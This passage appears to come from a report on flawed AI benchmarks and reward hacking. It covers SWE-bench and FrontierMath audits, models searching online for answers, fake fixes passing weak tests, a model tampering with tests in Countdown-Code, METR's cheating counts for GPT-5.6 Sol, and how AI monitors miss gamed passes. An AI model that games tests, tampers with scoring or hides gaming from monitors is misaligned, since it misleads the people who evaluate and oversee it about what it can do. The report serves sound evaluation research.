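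| | Fair test | Test that requires an unstated name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes from memory | 10 | 10 |
| Passes from skill | 45 | 1 |
| Share of passes from memory | 18% | 91% |

The recalled fixes are correct programs, so they are acceptable when the goal is only to repair the fault, but they are false acceptances when the goal is to find out whether the model could repair a fault it has never seen.

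A model with internet access may be able to look up the answers instead of remembering them. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the company Scale AI caught models searching online for answers to test questions. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels the collection "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731) as broken.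 In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1 per cent of the 731) were classed as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent.

The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the same 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 did. Some of these may be incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were weak, a fault the agents found in 4.1 per cent of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. But subtracting one pass for every task with weak tests still leaves 26 passes by the first count and about 36 by the second. In those cases the model met a requirement that the description had omitted or misstated, either by guessing it or by remembering it.

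Answer keys can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and a program checks each model's answer against an answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems; the final figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

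Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected problems, though the rankings stayed similar. Wrong answer keys would explain the increase, because a wrong key rejects every correct answer and rewards a model only for making the same mistake. If all 147 faults had made the answer key wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58 per cent on the old version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids answer keys by requiring complete Lean proofs, so its results depend on the formal statements of the problems instead.

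### Tests that accept wrong work

Measuring false acceptances requires searching for wrong programs that pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models search for such programs on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then ran each program that passed and compared its behaviour with that of the original human fix.

On 22.4 per cent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a program that passed the tests but behaved differently from the original fix. With the same tests and instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. A false-acceptance rate therefore means little without a description of the search that produced it. Some of the differences may be harmless. Only 21.8 per cent of the tasks had a program from the newer model that differed from the original fix on a case mentioned in the task description.

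Rajan also found that some tests are hard to pass with a fake fix. Each model normally saw the first lines of the original fix, with a warning not to copy it. When he withheld those lines from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31 per cent of the passing programs it offered as fakes were the original fix. If a fix is only a few lines long, writing the real one may be the easiest way to pass the test.

Programs that models write when trying to solve a task are wrong much less often. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, from a collection that other researchers had used to train a coding model. On a case that the task described, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the original fix. AI reviewers, whose judgements no person checked, considered most of these differences harmless or unclear. They put the share of wrong solutions at 6.9 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent across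 reviews.

For DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, deliberate attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but AI review judged only 12 of 1,344 passing programs (about 0.9 per cent) on its public leaderboard to be wrong. An attack on 61 scientific computing tasks failed on all of them, although another method found some graders in that field too lenient. These low rates fit the earlier calculation, in which a few false acceptances did little damage as long as most candidates were good.

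A new search can still find wrong programs that pass repaired tests. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time, Rajan found wrong programs that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Larger projects have more behaviour that tests can fail to check. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) summarises SpecBench, a set of 30 projects ranging from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. Every leading model passed nearly all the tests it could see but failed some hidden tests designed to resemble real use. Like the contractor's lookup table, one program just stored the test cases, in 2,900 lines.

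### One model, three time horizons

Once evaluators have found gamed attempts, they still have to decide how to count them. METR measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

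| Rule for attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and games five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the evaluator counts the gamed attempts as failures, 70 per cent if they count as successes, and 40 per cent if they are left out. An evaluator who counts them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved any of those five tasks honestly, while one who counts them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that they were no harder or easier for the model than the rest. The time horizon is the task length at which the success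 rate crosses 50 per cent, so the choice of rule can change whether the model's success rate on these tasks is above or below that threshold.

Excluding attempts also left METR with no results for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced different figures.

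METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Does training make false acceptances more common?

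If a training program rewards wrong answers that pass the tests, the model might learn to produce more of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short programming tasks, basing one copy's reward on the original tests, about three per task, and the other's on about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random starting points, then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 tasks that were new to them.

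During training, the model with the weak tests earned rewards 8.37 percentage points higher than the model with the stricter tests. On the new tasks, the model with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable gap. The stricter tests removed a lot of false reward but made almost no difference to what the model could do.

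The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, even in a follow-up twice as long. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the wrong one. Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by having the original model write 16 programs for each task before training. The tasks on which more of its passing programs failed the extra tests were mostly the same ones that later rewarded wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.80.

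The extra tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong. In most of the others, the extra tests were at fault, the case was outside what the task required, or the program hit a limit on time or memory. Two other small models gave similar results. But all three were far smaller than the models that companies sell, and training was short, so the study doesn't rule out worse effects in stronger models.

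In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could earn its reward either by solving number puzzles or by tampering with the tests. About 1.2 per cent of the examples in its earlier training showed tampering. During reinforcement learning, its test score rose while the share of puzzles it solved collapsed. Gao and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this with learned reward models. The tampering also carried over to ordinary programming tasks.

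In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for the disagreement. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. They kept the number of checker errors constant and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

Suppose the checker accepts 99 as an answer to 7 × 8 but not to any of the other 63 questions. Whenever the model answers 99 to one of those 63, training makes that answer less likely. Because the model uses the same internal settings for every question, this also makes 99 less likely for 7 × 8. If the checker instead accepts 99 for all 64 questions, training on every question makes 99 more likely.

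| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Wrong share of accepted answers after training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each question | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same one for every question | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Before training, about 12.8 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. Training removed most of the errors that were specific to one question, but its effect on the shared error is much less certain. The ten runs ended between 2 and 56 per cent, with a median of 11 per cent, slightly below the starting level. With a larger training step size, all ten runs ended above that level. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own separate settings, the number of questions sharing an error no longer mattered, as their explanation predicts.

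This fits the two larger experiments. The wrong programs that Zhang examined were mostly specific to one task, while a method of interfering with the tests in *Countdown-Code* could presumably work on every puzzle. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways, and Li and colleagues present their explanation only as a hypothesis. If it is right, error counts are a poor guide to which of a checker's errors to repair. In their experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. They recommend starting with mistakes that the model already makes across many questions.

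### Stricter checks during training

The strongest evidence that better checks can help comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team. When training models on software tasks, the team used an AI judge to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match their tests. It also added a monitoring system that checked for gaming in both the final program and the full record of the model's actions.

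| Passes on three versions of SWE-bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With gaming | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Without gaming | 40.22% | 60.53% |

If both rows are shares of all attempts, honest passes rose by 20 points while the total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so someone who looked only at the total would have thought the better model was worse.

These figures don't separate the effects of the two changes, and they include only the gaming that the Qwen Team could recognise. Zhong and colleagues found that their AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of gamed passes on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, where a model could give a plausible excuse for the change it had made.

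Restricting what a model could reach also seems to have helped. The Qwen Team had already removed later versions of the code from the task files and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. In the remaining attempts, the pass rate was 60 per cent overall, 41 per cent when a model interfered with the scoring software, and 72 per cent when it found an existing solution. The lower rate for interference doesn't prove that it was useless, because a model may have tried it mainly on tasks where it was already failing.

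Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming a test makes the monitor another proxy under optimisation pressure. METR warns that such training rewards gaming that the monitor can't detect, and cites work by OpenAI in which this sometimes happened. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring and then fixing them, which is harder but removes the reward for gaming.

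The Qwen Team argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, so no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. Its results support this only for test suites on open-ended software tasks, where each new model may find a weakness that earlier ones missed. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they behave as required. But the theorem allows sound checks, which never accept a bad program but reject some good ones, and these don't weaken as models improve.
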